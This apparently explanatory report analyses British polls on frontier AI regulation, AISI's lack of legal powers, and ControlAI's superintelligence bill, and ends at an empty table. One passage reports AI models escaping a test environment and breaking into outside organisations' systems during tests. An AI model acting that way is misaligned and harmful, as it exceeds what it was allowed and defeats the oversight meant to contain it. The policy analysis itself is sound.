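# British polling on binding frontier AI law and legal powers for the AI Security Institute

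## What the polls ask about, and how such polls are made

Since 2023, campaign groups, research institutes, broadcasters and industry bodies have paid polling companies to ask people in Britain how far the law should control frontier AI. The term means the most capable current general-purpose AI models, which a handful of companies build. The questions have covered compulsory testing before release, whether a public body should be able to stop an unsafe model, and whether to outlaw superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at most tasks. Campaigners for a law aimed at frontier developers and people who want a broader AI law both cite the answers. Ministers and industry groups interpret public opinion differently. Several of the questions concern the AI Security Institute (AISI), a small government body that can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

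### What AISI can and cannot do

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, launched the AI Security Institute as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the close of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, then four months old, and its job was to test new models before and after release.

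The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's parent ministry, set the limits of its role at the start in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The institute "is not a regulator". It would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions, and companies would share information with it voluntarily. The department justified some of this caution on technical grounds, saying that tests may fail to find the full extent of what a model can do or to show that its safeguards work.

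The AI Security Institute (AISI) now reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million of funding a year. In practice, a company gives it access to a model before launch, and its researchers test, for example, how much the model helps with a cyber-attack or how well it evades attempts to control it. They inform ministers and work with the company on fixes, but the company decides what to do. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that AISI has no authority to make a developer change a model or to rule that a model is too dangerous for release.

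An episode in autumn 2026 showed how much AISI's testing depends on AI companies' consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) recount in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the White House asked the leading laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI had no legal means of obtaining the models during the gap, and regained access after 17 days. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that testing had resumed and that the models included Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The arrangement remains voluntary, and at the end of November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still "offering" companies AISI's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

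The AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, which matters for reading older polls. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February, as he reminded the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter (Kyle, 2025). He made it formal in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), dated 24 February. He argued that "Security" fitted the team's existing work on serious risks, such as AI help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and said that free speech and bias had never been its subject. He added a team to research criminal misuse but no legal powers. YouGov had carried out the most cited poll on these questions, for the campaign group ControlAI, on 16 and 17 January 2025, so its respondents were answering about the "Safety" Institute,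 which was the same body with the same lack of powers.

### What Labour promised

In its 2024 manifesto, *Change*, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The promise takes up half a sentence on page 35, and the other half is about banning the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Labour did not mention AISI, testing or licences there, or say what the rules would require the companies to do.

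Kyle had been more specific in opposition. In February 2024 he said that a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share test results. The law firm Bird & Bird recalled this plan that summer in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, but found no detail in the new government's legislative programme. Early in 2025 ministers repeated the manifesto promise in a written statement to the UK Parliament. They added that the law would be "highly targeted", would build on voluntary commitments companies had made at a summit in Seoul, and would strengthen the institute's role. The UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026.

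So a respondent who supports "Labour's promise" supports binding rules of some kind. The pollster, or the client, has to fill in the kind.

### What each proposed power would change

Five proposals recur in the polls and in the debate around them. They differ most in who gets the last word on a release.

| Proposal | What an Act of Parliament would add | Who decides whether a model comes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
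| Statutory footing for AISI | A legal existence, so that ministers could not abolish AISI without going back to Parliament | The company |
| Mandatory pre-deployment testing | A duty on developers to have a model tested for dangers before release | The company, unless the Act also sets a pass mark |
| Blocking power | Authority for a public body to stop a release or withdraw a product | The company, subject to a veto |
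| Licensing regime | A duty to get official permission before building or releasing certain systems | The licensing body |
| Ban | A prohibition on building a defined kind of AI at all | Parliament, in advance |

Statutory footing is the easiest of these to misread. On 10 January 2025 MPs published the government's reply to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's earlier inquiry, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, ministers said they would put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its *voluntary* collaboration with developers. The institute could still only ask developers to cooperate. YouGov began its fieldwork six days later, and Perrigo describes the pledge it tested as enshrining the institute in law,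 "giving it power to act as a regulator". That is a much bigger change than the one ministers had just described, and a person could sensibly favour one and oppose the other.

Poll questions about testing pose a similar problem. AISI already tests models, so it could administer a duty to *have a model tested* as soon as an Act gave it the powers. ControlAI's January 2025 poll instead framed the duty as one to *prove a model safe*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in 2023 its tests would not do. Depending on how strictly a regulator read the word "prove", such a law could work as a testing rule or as something close to a ban.

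Reformers disagree about who should have the power to block AI systems. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, listed ten gaps in UK law, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment and the lack of a legal right of access to models. It wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay or prohibit deployment and pause risky training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. AISI would supply the technical evidence. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning AISI itself into the regulator, with a board that could order a shutdown. A poll question about "giving AISI powers" therefore tests support for ControlAI's design, and people who support one design may not support the other.

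The same ControlAI brief describes a licensing system in detail. Developers would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) to train. Data centres and cloud companies above a certain computing speed would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically if the application added no significant new capability. This system would cover many more companies than Labour's "handful of companies".

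A ban does not require inspecting any particular model. ControlAI would forbid systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, and certain behaviours, such as an AI escaping its environment or improving other AI systems. Polling on this is difficult because nobody has built the systems it would ban, so respondents have to imagine them from a few words. One respondent might take "smarter than human" to mean a chess program, and another a machine that runs the country.

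### How an online panel poll works

YouGov and its main competitors do most of their British polling on online panels. A panel is a standing list of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for points they can exchange for money or vouchers. When they join, they tell the company their age, sex, region, education and past votes. For each survey, the company invites some of them and sets quotas, which are targets for how many people of each type should answer, such as women over 65, graduates or people in Scotland. The whole survey can take two days.

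The people who answer never match the population exactly, so the company weights their answers. Suppose under-30s make up 18% of adults but 12% of those who responded. Each under-30 then counts as 18/12 = 1.5 people, and everyone else as 82/88, or about 0.93. Companies weight by several characteristics at once.

Weighting can give some panel members' answers more weight, but it cannot add people who never go online or would never join a survey panel. Their views on AI could plausibly differ from those of panel members of the same age and region. Some research institutes pay for a slower design, in which the survey company picks addresses at random and writes to the people who live there. This reduces the problem, but many people ignore the letter.

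Members of the British Polling Council, the industry's standards body, must publish their tables once a client has made a result public. The tables give the exact wording of each question, the dates, the client, the number of people interviewed, and a breakdown of answers by groups such as age, region and vote. Press reports rarely include all this detail. A headline figure for "support" commonly combines people who strongly support a proposal with those who only tend to support it, and only the tables show the split.

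The client who commissions a poll chooses which proposals to test, whether to mention any drawbacks, and often the order of the questions. A campaign group will typically send a draft to the polling company, whose researchers edit it and may refuse a question they think is leading. The client cannot change people's answers, but asking five questions about AI disasters may well affect how they answer a sixth about regulation. A commissioned result can still be accurate, but understanding it requires reading the question as closely as the percentage.

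### What the margin of error covers

The January 2025 poll had 2,344 respondents, and one of its results was 60% support. Treat those people as a simple random sample, in which every adult in Britain had the same chance of selection. The usual margin of error for a share p among n people is then

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

Here p × (1 − p) is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Dividing by 2,344 gives about 0.000102, the square root of that is about 0.0101, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0198. The margin is plus or minus 2 percentage points, so the range runs from 58% to 62%. The factor 1.96 sets the confidence at 95%, which means that if someone drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true figure.

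Smaller groups have wider margins. For 300 people, such as the respondents in one region, the same calculation gives about 5.5 points. Comparing polls also adds uncertainty, so a gap of less than about 2.8 points between two independent polls of this size, both near 60%, could easily be chance. Weighting reduces precision somewhat too. If half the respondents counted as 0.5 of a person and half as 1.5, the 2,344 would give about the same precision as a simple random sample of 1,875, and the margin would grow to 2.2 points. Even that figure is approximate, because a panel is not a random sample.

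The formula uses only p and n. It measures how far the result might have moved if the company had happened to reach different people with the same question. Wording that pushes respondents towards "yes" does so in every sample, so interviewing more people does not reduce the bias. With 234,400 respondents, the margin would shrink to 0.2 points, but the result would be just as skewed.

### Three ways in which the question moves the answer

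Acquiescence bias is the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever statement is put to them. In an invented example, a pollster asks half of a sample whether they agree that "the government should be able to block unsafe AI models", and 70% agree. The other half see the statement "companies should decide for themselves when to release AI models", and 45% agree. The two figures add up to 115%, so if the halves are alike, at least 15% of people would have agreed with both statements, even though the statements conflict. Pollsters can reduce this bias by showing respondents both statements together and asking which comes closer to their view.

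The same result can be honestly reported in two ways, depending on whether "don't know" answers are included. Suppose, again inventing the numbers, that 48% support a licensing regime, 22% oppose it and 30% don't know. A client can report 48% support, or exclude the undecided and report 69% (48 of the remaining 70). If the survey doesn't offer "don't know" as an option, people who have never thought about AI licences must pick a side or abandon the survey, and their guesses are counted as opinions. Two polls on the same proposal are comparable only if they treated undecided people in the same way.

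A trade-off question makes respondents choose between two goods, or accept a stated drawback. "Should AI models have to pass a government safety test before release?" mentions no drawback. An invented trade-off version might add "even if British hospitals got new AI tools a year later than American ones?" Support would probably fall, but the lower figure would have a weakness too, because the question's writer made up the one-year delay. If the real delay would be two weeks or five years, the poll has measured opinion on a different trade-off from the real one.

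## The case that the public has asked for a frontier AI law

ControlAI, the campaign group behind the most cited of these polls, argues that voters want binding rules on the few most powerful AI systems, and that Labour promised such rules but the government has not produced them. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes ControlAI as a non-profit that warns of an "extinction risk" from superintelligent systems (*Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). ControlAI's executive director, Andrea Miotti, told Perrigo in February 2025 that ministers seemed to be setting their promises aside for "the shiny attraction of growth". A month earlier Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, had announced that AI would be "mainlined into the veins" of the nation.

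Miotti thinks Britain can pass the law and still have economic growth. Many in the industry blame the European Union's AI Act, which covers AI across the economy, for holding back European technology companies. He proposes "narrow, targeted, surgical AI regulation" that would apply only to the models with the biggest risks, so it should have little effect on a firm selling software that analyses X-rays. He says people want AI systems that help them rather than replace them, and that nobody should pursue superintelligence until developers know how to prove it is safe.

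To support all of this, the polls have to show that people want binding rules and that they want those rules confined to a small group of systems. ControlAI's polls are fairly good evidence that people want rules, but much weaker evidence about which systems people want the rules to cover.

### What YouGov found in 2023 and 2025

YouGov ran a poll for ControlAI on 18 and 19 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit and before AISI existed. ControlAI announced the results a week later in *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), without giving a sample size. For the January 2025 poll, YouGov questioned 2,344 adults online and weighted the answers to represent all UK adults, according to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025).

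ControlAI paraphrases its questions in both publications, so the proposals below use the campaign's wording, except the one on proof of safety, which uses Perrigo's. ControlAI gives only the share in support for January 2025, but for October 2023 it also gives some of the opposing and undecided shares, shown here in brackets.

| Subject | October 2023 | January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof of safety | No figure | 87% for a law making developers prove systems safe before release |
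| Testing | No figure | 82% for mandatory AISI testing of advanced models |
| Liability | 79% for holding technology companies liable for harms | 82% for holding companies accountable for AI-related harms |
| Large-scale computing | 74% for registering large training runs (8% against, 18% don't know) | 76% for monitoring large computing clusters |
| Control over development | 71% for regulating the creation of models (9% against, 20% don't know) | 71% for a licensing regime |
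| Control over release | 70% for government power to prohibit a release | No figure |
| Oversight body | 78% for a global watchdog (8% against) | 74% for AISI as a regulator |

Two polls taken 15 months apart got similar answers to questions on similar subjects. The questions differ too much to show a trend, but the similar answers make it unlikely that either poll was a fluke.

ControlAI published the opposition to three of the 2023 proposals in the table, and it was small. In another question, 69% supported limits on AI models that "we don't currently understand" and 11% opposed them. Most people who did not support these proposals were undecided. In the January column, the widest gap is between proof of safety and licensing, which had 16 points less support. The people behind that gap may not have known what an AI licence was, just as 20% had no view in 2023 on regulating the creation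 of models. They may also have thought licences went too far, just as 24% in 2023 opposed slowing the increase in AI capabilities. Support figures alone can't show which explanation is right, and the answer would matter to a minister deciding whether to introduce licensing.

ControlAI also uses the 2023 poll to argue that neither main party would lose voters by legislating. The group reports that 63% of Conservative voters and 73% of Labour voters thought AI was an important issue for public policy. The global watchdog had the support of 85% of people who voted Remain in the EU referendum and 81% of those who voted Leave, an unusually small gap for a question in British politics. Both figures are above the overall 78%, so support must have been lower among respondents who had voted neither way, including those who were too young to vote.

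### How much the wording could explain

A 2023 poll asked whether companies should register training runs, the long computations in which developers turn data into models. Few people outside the industry are likely to have had a settled view on this, yet 82% of respondents gave an opinion, and nine in ten of those agreed. ControlAI takes this as a sign of strength because respondents could have chosen "don't know" and most didn't. The result is consistent with both a firm public view that someone should keep watch over AI companies and acquiescence bias, the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever statement they are given.

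Acquiescence probably can't account for the whole majority. If a quarter of all respondents had agreed out of habit and would, on reflection, have opposed registration, the result would still be 49% to 33% in favour, a much smaller but clear lead.

In the same poll, 69% thought that the government should be able to regulate today's most advanced AI, and 70% thought that it should be able to prohibit a model's release. Prohibition is a much stronger measure, so one would expect fewer people to support it. Support was no lower, which suggests that many people were expressing a general attitude to AI companies rather than weighing the particular power.

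Respondents seem to have drawn more distinctions in January 2025. A habit of agreeing would raise every figure in a poll, so the differences between the figures are more trustworthy than their level. Compulsory testing by AISI had 82% support and making AISI a regulator had 74%, so at least 8% of respondents supported the testing but not the change to a regulator. If respondents understood the choice, some of them wanted AISI to inform decisions about releasing models but not to make them.

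What YouGov told respondents about AISI before asking that question matters a good deal, because most of them could not have known what the institute was. Published accounts of the question differ. ControlAI says it asked about empowering AISI as a regulator. Perrigo says it asked about a Labour election pledge to do so by law, though the manifesto did not mention AISI. If the question did present the idea as a Labour promise, respondents were judging the institute's legal status, its powers, whether a party should keep its word, and perhaps Labour itself. Hardly anyone opposes keeping promises, so that would have pushed the figure up. Naming Labour could have pushed it down among people who dislike the party. The 74% alone doesn't show which effect was larger.

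ControlAI also asked people to choose between two approaches, a format that normally reduces acquiescence bias. It reports, without figures, that respondents "consistently and decisively" preferred stronger oversight. Its summary describes one option as "the current unregulated approach" and the other as a government-supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers". If the questionnaire used similar wording, it gave respondents a benefit of the supervised framework but only a criticism of the current approach. A fairer question would have included the intended benefit of each approach, such as faster access to new products under the lighter one.

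ControlAI calls the January results a "public mandate", which implies support for its programme as a whole. But majorities for each part do not guarantee a majority for the whole. For two proposals, the smallest possible overlap is the sum of the two shares minus 100, so at least 58% (87 + 71 − 100) favoured both proof of safety and licensing. For three proposals, it is the sum minus 200, so as few as 21% (71 + 74 + 76 − 200) could have backed all of licensing, AISI as a regulator and the monitoring of computing clusters. The true figure is surely much higher, since people who like one control tend to like the others, and it could be as high as 71%. YouGov could calculate it from the individual answers.

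The weakest part of the case is the claim that people want narrow rules. The January questions about testing and computing clusters were limited to advanced models and large clusters. But the proposal with the most support, as Perrigo describes it, would make "AI developers" prove their systems safe, which on its face includes the company with the X-ray software. The most popular measure in the 2023 poll was a ban on deepfakes, fake images or recordings of real people, which 86% supported and 5% opposed. That measure had nothing to do with frontier models. ControlAI's figures support a wide-ranging AI law as well as they support a narrow one.

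### The statement, the coalition and the letter

The January 2025 poll came out alongside a statement in which 16 lawmakers from both main parties asked the government for new laws aimed specifically at superintelligent systems. Their reasoning, which Perrigo quotes, closely follows Miotti's. They wrote that specialised AI in fields such as science and medicine brings growth and better public services, whereas superintelligence would "compromise national and global security". They said Britain could have the benefits by keeping its promise to regulate the most powerful systems.

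The poll and the lawmakers' statement supported each other in public, though they were not quite about the same thing. In the poll's headline result, 87% wanted proof of safety before release. The result closest to the lawmakers' request was that 60% favoured outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI, the lowest figure ControlAI published from the poll.

Alex Sobel, the Labour and Co-operative MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, became the campaign's main advocate in the Commons. In December 2025 he made the case for regulation to his own party in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). In 2026 he wrote that he had joined more than 125 parliamentarians in supporting ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. He wanted ministers to treat superintelligence as a national security threat and to put AI safety on the agenda when Britain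 chairs the G20 in 2027.

By then campaigners could cite incidents as well as polls. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had compromised three organisations during tests. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) presents Sobel's bill as following these incidents. The January 2025 poll is now dated, because its respondents answered 18 months before the Hugging Face break-in, when nearly all of them knew of AI escaping its environment only from fiction.

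On 11 September 2026, three days after Sobel introduced his bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking him to support it. They also asked him to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement through "a coalition of the willing". ControlAI published the letter. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Labour's John McDonnell signed, as did Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland.

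The 125 parliamentarians endorsed binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which is close to what Labour promised in 2024. The 70 who signed the letter endorsed a particular bill that goes a good deal further.

### What Sobel's bill would do

ControlAI drafted the bill and published it on 7 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The group titled its draft the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, but Parliament lists it as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill.

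The draft bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, which are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The drafters avoided defining it by intelligence, so a system that outperformed every human mathematician but could not defeat the state would be legal. ControlAI's poll had asked about "smarter-than-human" AI, so a respondent who said yes was agreeing to a different ban from the one in the bill.

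Developing such a system intentionally, or with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so, would be a crime, and so would deploying or operating one. An individual could be imprisoned for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would also have to order that relevant items, such as trained models, be forfeited and normally destroyed.

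Nobody has built a superintelligence, so most of the bill's practical effect would come from its rules on what the draft calls precursors, of which there are three kinds.

- **Resources.** The Home Secretary could designate large suppliers of AI computing power, who would have to keep a register of their customers, record what each used the computing for as far as they knew, and send regular returns. Any supplier that suspected a customer of breaking the Act would have to report it.
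- **Skills.** The draft names four that an AI might exercise without meaningful human control: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into doing serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Ministers would write regulations telling developers how to avoid materially improving these skills, for example by filtering training data.
- **Accelerants.** These are research goals that would bring superintelligence much closer. The draft names one, the automation of AI research itself, and intentional work on it would carry the same penalties as building a superintelligence.

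Some of this is hard to call surgical. Under the draft, work designed to materially improve one of the four skills counts as facilitating superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. On a plain reading, a security company could be prosecuted for training an AI to break into networks unaided, even if its aim was to find the weak points before criminals did. ControlAI could reply that a dangerous system would need exactly these skills, and that an exception for well-meaning developers would exempt every AI laboratory in the world. Other provisions do soften the effect. Ministers' regulations would have to impose burdens proportionate to the risk, and individuals would have a defence if they could not reasonably have known that they were contributing to an offence and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it.

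Inspectors could enter business premises, demand access to any AI system, test it, and forbid the developer to watch or record the tests. That would provide the legal right of access that AISI lacks. The Home Secretary could also issue an emergency direction to stop an activity or restrict a system's use if one of the four skills was approaching a level that endangered national security. A direction could last up to six months at a time, and the developer need not have broken any rule. This form of blocking power has some support in the October 2023 poll, in which 70% wanted the government to be able to prohibit a release.

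Sobel's draft bill omits several of the more popular measures in the January 2025 poll. It contains no general duty to have models tested before release, no duty to prove them safe, no licensing regime and no scheme to compensate people harmed by AI. It does not mention AISI, though the Home Secretary could delegate enforcement to a public authority, which might be AISI. Of the six January proposals in the table above, only the monitoring of large computing clusters is plainly in the bill. The other January questions match ControlAI's earlier design for a new regulator much better. An MP who cited the 87% or the 74% in support of Sobel's bill would be citing support for a different proposal.

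The offences would cover only activities in the United Kingdom. An American company could train a model entirely in America without committing an offence, but it could not operate a superintelligence in Britain. Under the draft, the Home Secretary would therefore have to seek a worldwide ban by treaty and convene at least one ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. The government would also have to write plans for the appearance of a superintelligence anywhere in the world and rehearse them twice a year.

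### The bill in the Commons

Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbench MP to make a short speech for a new law. It was a private member's bill, put forward by an individual MP rather than the government. Such bills rarely become law, and MPs often use them to raise awareness and put pressure on ministers. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* calls this one arguably the most significant legislative move on AI safety in the UK to date, but judges it unlikely to get much further. The government declined to support the bill, though Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that it was exploring narrower measures.

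The next stage was the second reading, the first debate on a bill's general principles, which the Commons had scheduled for Friday 13 November 2026. According to Parallel Parliament, a private member's bill is unlikely to progress unless it is near the top of the day's list or can expect unanimous consent, and the best places usually go to MPs who have won a ballot. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed Sobel's bill twelfth of 28, behind bills on subjects including housing and planning, cancer strategy, coastal health services and lottery operators' licences. In that position and without government support, it had very little chance of a proper debate. The calendar gives only the day's agenda, so it does not show whether MPs reached the bill, objected to it or postponed it to another Friday.

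## The case for a broader AI law, and the surveys behind it

On 14 September 2026, six days after Alex Sobel introduced his superintelligence bill, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which he chairs, asked for a much wider law. The cross-party committee of MPs and peers wants rules for AI in every sector and a single regulator to enforce them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank that works on the social benefits of data and AI, also argues for binding rules across the field. Supporters of a broader law see frontier models as one of many sources of harm, along with programs that help decide who gets a loan or a welfare payment.

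The polls behind the case for a broader AI law come from outside the superintelligence campaign, and one has a better sample than an ordinary online panel can provide. They are good evidence that most people want public bodies to have legal power over AI, but weaker evidence of views on frontier AI, because the questions were mostly about AI products or AI in general.

### What the Joint Committee proposed

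Much of the committee's case concerns who is responsible when AI does harm. In its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI*, the committee argued that British laws apply to AI mainly at the point of use, so responsibility falls on the organisation using a system rather than the company that designed it. *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026) repeats an example from the committee's report in which AI workplace monitoring leads to unfounded disciplinary action. The employee may never learn that AI played a part, and so may not know what to challenge.

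The committee would sort AI systems by risk. Low-risk systems would face few requirements, while those with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them. Parliament would ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the bans would also cover developing very powerful AI, such as superintelligence, that may be able to evade human control. The broad law would therefore contain a version of the ban in Sobel's bill, although the committee's press release does not mention that ban.

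AISI would get a statutory footing, and developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to it for testing. A new oversight body could also test systems, block a launch, order a product off the market, punish companies and order remedies for individuals. The Commons business committee backed a similar design two months later. Dividing the work this way fits AISI's expertise, because discrimination is one of the Joint Committee's main concerns and Peter Kyle said in 2025 that bias had never been AISI's subject.

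Ludlam and her co-authors, of the law firm Brabners, doubt that one regulator could know enough about fields as different as healthcare and legal services. They also report a worry in the technology sector that AI products are never finished, because developers keep updating them. A regulator that approved a medical chatbot in March would have to decide whether to approve it again after an update in April. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that the privacy problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", Mondaq reports.

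The government's reply was due by 14 November. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the deadline passed with no commitments, and that the group joined others in writing to the Prime Minister and the AI minister to complain.

### The Ada Lovelace and Turing survey

The most careful of the surveys is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), carried out with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It used a panel run by the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen), which invites people chosen at random rather than taking volunteers. NatCen approached 5,650 panel members between 25 October and 24 November 2024, and 3,513 UK adults answered, including 222 interviewed by telephone because they did not use the internet or preferred to talk.

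That partly addresses the weakness of ordinary online panels, but the researchers say that people with few digital skills are probably still underrepresented. They also recruited extra Black, Asian and low-income respondents, then weighted each group back to its share of the population.

The researchers asked how important it was that the government or independent regulators should have each of four powers:

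- to stop the use of an AI product if it causes harm
- to monitor the risks of AI systems actively
- to develop safety standards for the use of AI
- to get information about the safety of AI systems from their developers.

More than 75% said it was "very important" for the government or regulators to have such powers, rather than private companies alone. Eighty-eight percent thought the first power was important. Few people answered "don't know" or declined to say, whereas about a fifth had no view on some of the proposals in ControlAI's October 2023 poll.

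The Ada Lovelace Institute describes the first power in two ways. In its list of powers, the regulator may act if a product "causes harm", but where it reports the 88%, the regulator may act if the product is judged to pose a risk of serious harm. The second version is much closer to what a frontier bill would need, because it would let the regulator act on a test result instead of waiting for harm to occur.

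"Important" is also a weaker answer than "support". Someone can think it important that the state can withdraw a dangerous product and still oppose a particular bill because it costs too much or they dislike the proposed regulator. Some respondents may have assumed that the government already had this power, as it does for medical devices, so their answers would be little evidence of demand for a new law. The comparison with "private companies alone" also makes it easy to agree, since even a person who wanted companies to do nearly all the work could think the government should have a reserve power.

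The institutes' other much-quoted figure is that 72% said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. Respondents could tick as many items as they liked from a list of things that might reassure them, and the ability to appeal against an AI's decision came second, at 65%. Most people who ticked laws and regulations probably do want them, but the researchers didn't ask that. Of the 28% who didn't tick that option, some may have been comfortable already, and others may have thought that no law would help.

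In the previous survey, in 2022/23, the figure was 62%. The ten-point rise in two years may well reflect growing demand for regulation, but the researchers treat the comparison as indicative only. They questioned different people each time, and the earlier survey left out Northern Ireland. ChatGPT also became widely known between the two surveys, so people may have understood "AI" differently. NatCen has separately publicised a figure of around seven in ten, which it says holds across political orientations. That research was a collaboration with the same two institutes and probably draws on the same answers, so it is best not to count it as another poll.

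One survey result is less helpful to campaigners for a regulator. Asked who should be most responsible for ensuring AI is used safely, 58% chose an independent regulator and 58% chose the companies developing the technology. The share who chose both could be as low as 16% (58 + 58 − 100), though the institute's summary could give the impression that it was 58%. People aged 18 to 44 chose companies more often than regulators, and those over 55 did the reverse. Although 88% thought it important for the state to be able to stop a harmful product, about four in ten did not name an independent regulator as one of those most responsible for safety.

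### Later polls on regulators and testing

In December 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute published polling with a much higher figure. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports 89% support for an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and describes the polling as nationally representative. *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* (Hersey, 2025) notes that the results came out a day after the technology minister had effectively ruled out an overarching AI bill for the foreseeable future.

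The 58% support for a regulator in 2024 and the 89% a year later are not directly comparable, and the difference probably owes more to the form of the question than to a change of mind. In 2024 respondents chose from a list that also included companies, scientists and international standards bodies. The 89% appears to come from a question about the regulator itself, and people can approve of a regulator without thinking that it should bear the most responsibility. An academic survey of 11 countries in spring 2024, some months before the 58% result, had already found more than four in five Britons in favour of an independent authority.

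The Internet Watch Foundation, a hotline that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to stop their spread, commissioned a poll with a narrower purpose. Savanta (2026) interviewed 2,204 UK adults online between 6 and 9 March and weighted the answers by age, gender, region and social grade. The Foundation's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reports that 82% of those interviewed said the government should introduce regulation to make AI systems safe by design, and that 78% agreed that AI companies should have to test for AI-related harms before releasing products.

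The 78% is the best evidence from outside the superintelligence campaign that people want compulsory testing. It is close to the 82% who told ControlAI's pollsters that AISI should test advanced models. But the foundation's question, as the foundation reports it, was about requiring companies to do the testing, with no requirement for an outside check. A company could comply by testing its own model, as the large developers already do. Respondents were also asked whether they agreed with a statement, so acquiescence bias may have raised the figure.

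The 82% support for safety by design is less useful, because hardly anyone favours AI that is unsafe by design and the foundation is inconsistent about what the figure covers. Its press release opens by applying the 82% to "uncensored" AI systems, a small and notorious group of tools, but later applies it to AI systems in general, which would mean a rule for the whole industry.

The foundation published the poll alongside a report on how offenders use AI. Its analysts had identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. If the questionnaire mentioned such material before asking about regulation, that would have raised support, with good reason. But respondents would have been thinking about image and video generators, which usually take far less computing power to train than the largest language models. A frontier law with a high computing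 threshold, like the one in ControlAI's licensing proposal, could miss many of the tools that worry the foundation.

The Internet Watch Foundation is asking for an AI bill that would make testing compulsory before any AI system goes on the market. Ministers had already put clauses in the Crime and Policing Bill to let approved bodies, including the foundation, test models for their capacity to produce abuse images. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, the foundation welcomes the clauses but points out that permitting tests "is not the same as requiring them". AISI's tests of frontier models are likewise permitted but not required.

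One of the polls on the broader side of the debate, Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, does name AISI. It found that 78% favour giving "real powers" over AI safety to AISI "or similar". YouGov surveyed 2,911 UK adults for it in December 2025. The survey included extra respondents from ethnic minorities and marginal constituencies. The published margin of error is plus or minus 2.7 points, wider than the 1.8 that the simple formula gives for a sample of that size, probably because those extra respondents were weighted back down.

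The 78% is close to the 74% who supported making AISI a regulator in ControlAI's January 2025 poll. Both polls used YouGov's respondents, but different organisations commissioned them, so the earlier figure is less likely to be a product of ControlAI's questionnaire alone. The words "or similar" leave it unclear whether respondents wanted AISI or a new body to have the powers. "Real powers" could mean anything from a right to see a company's test results to a right to shut its model down.

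### Products and frontier models

The table lists these questions alongside what AISI does now. The wordings are summaries by the commissioning organisations or the press, and each answer in the second column applies only to its own question.

| What people were asked about | Answer | What AISI does now |
| --- | --- | --- |
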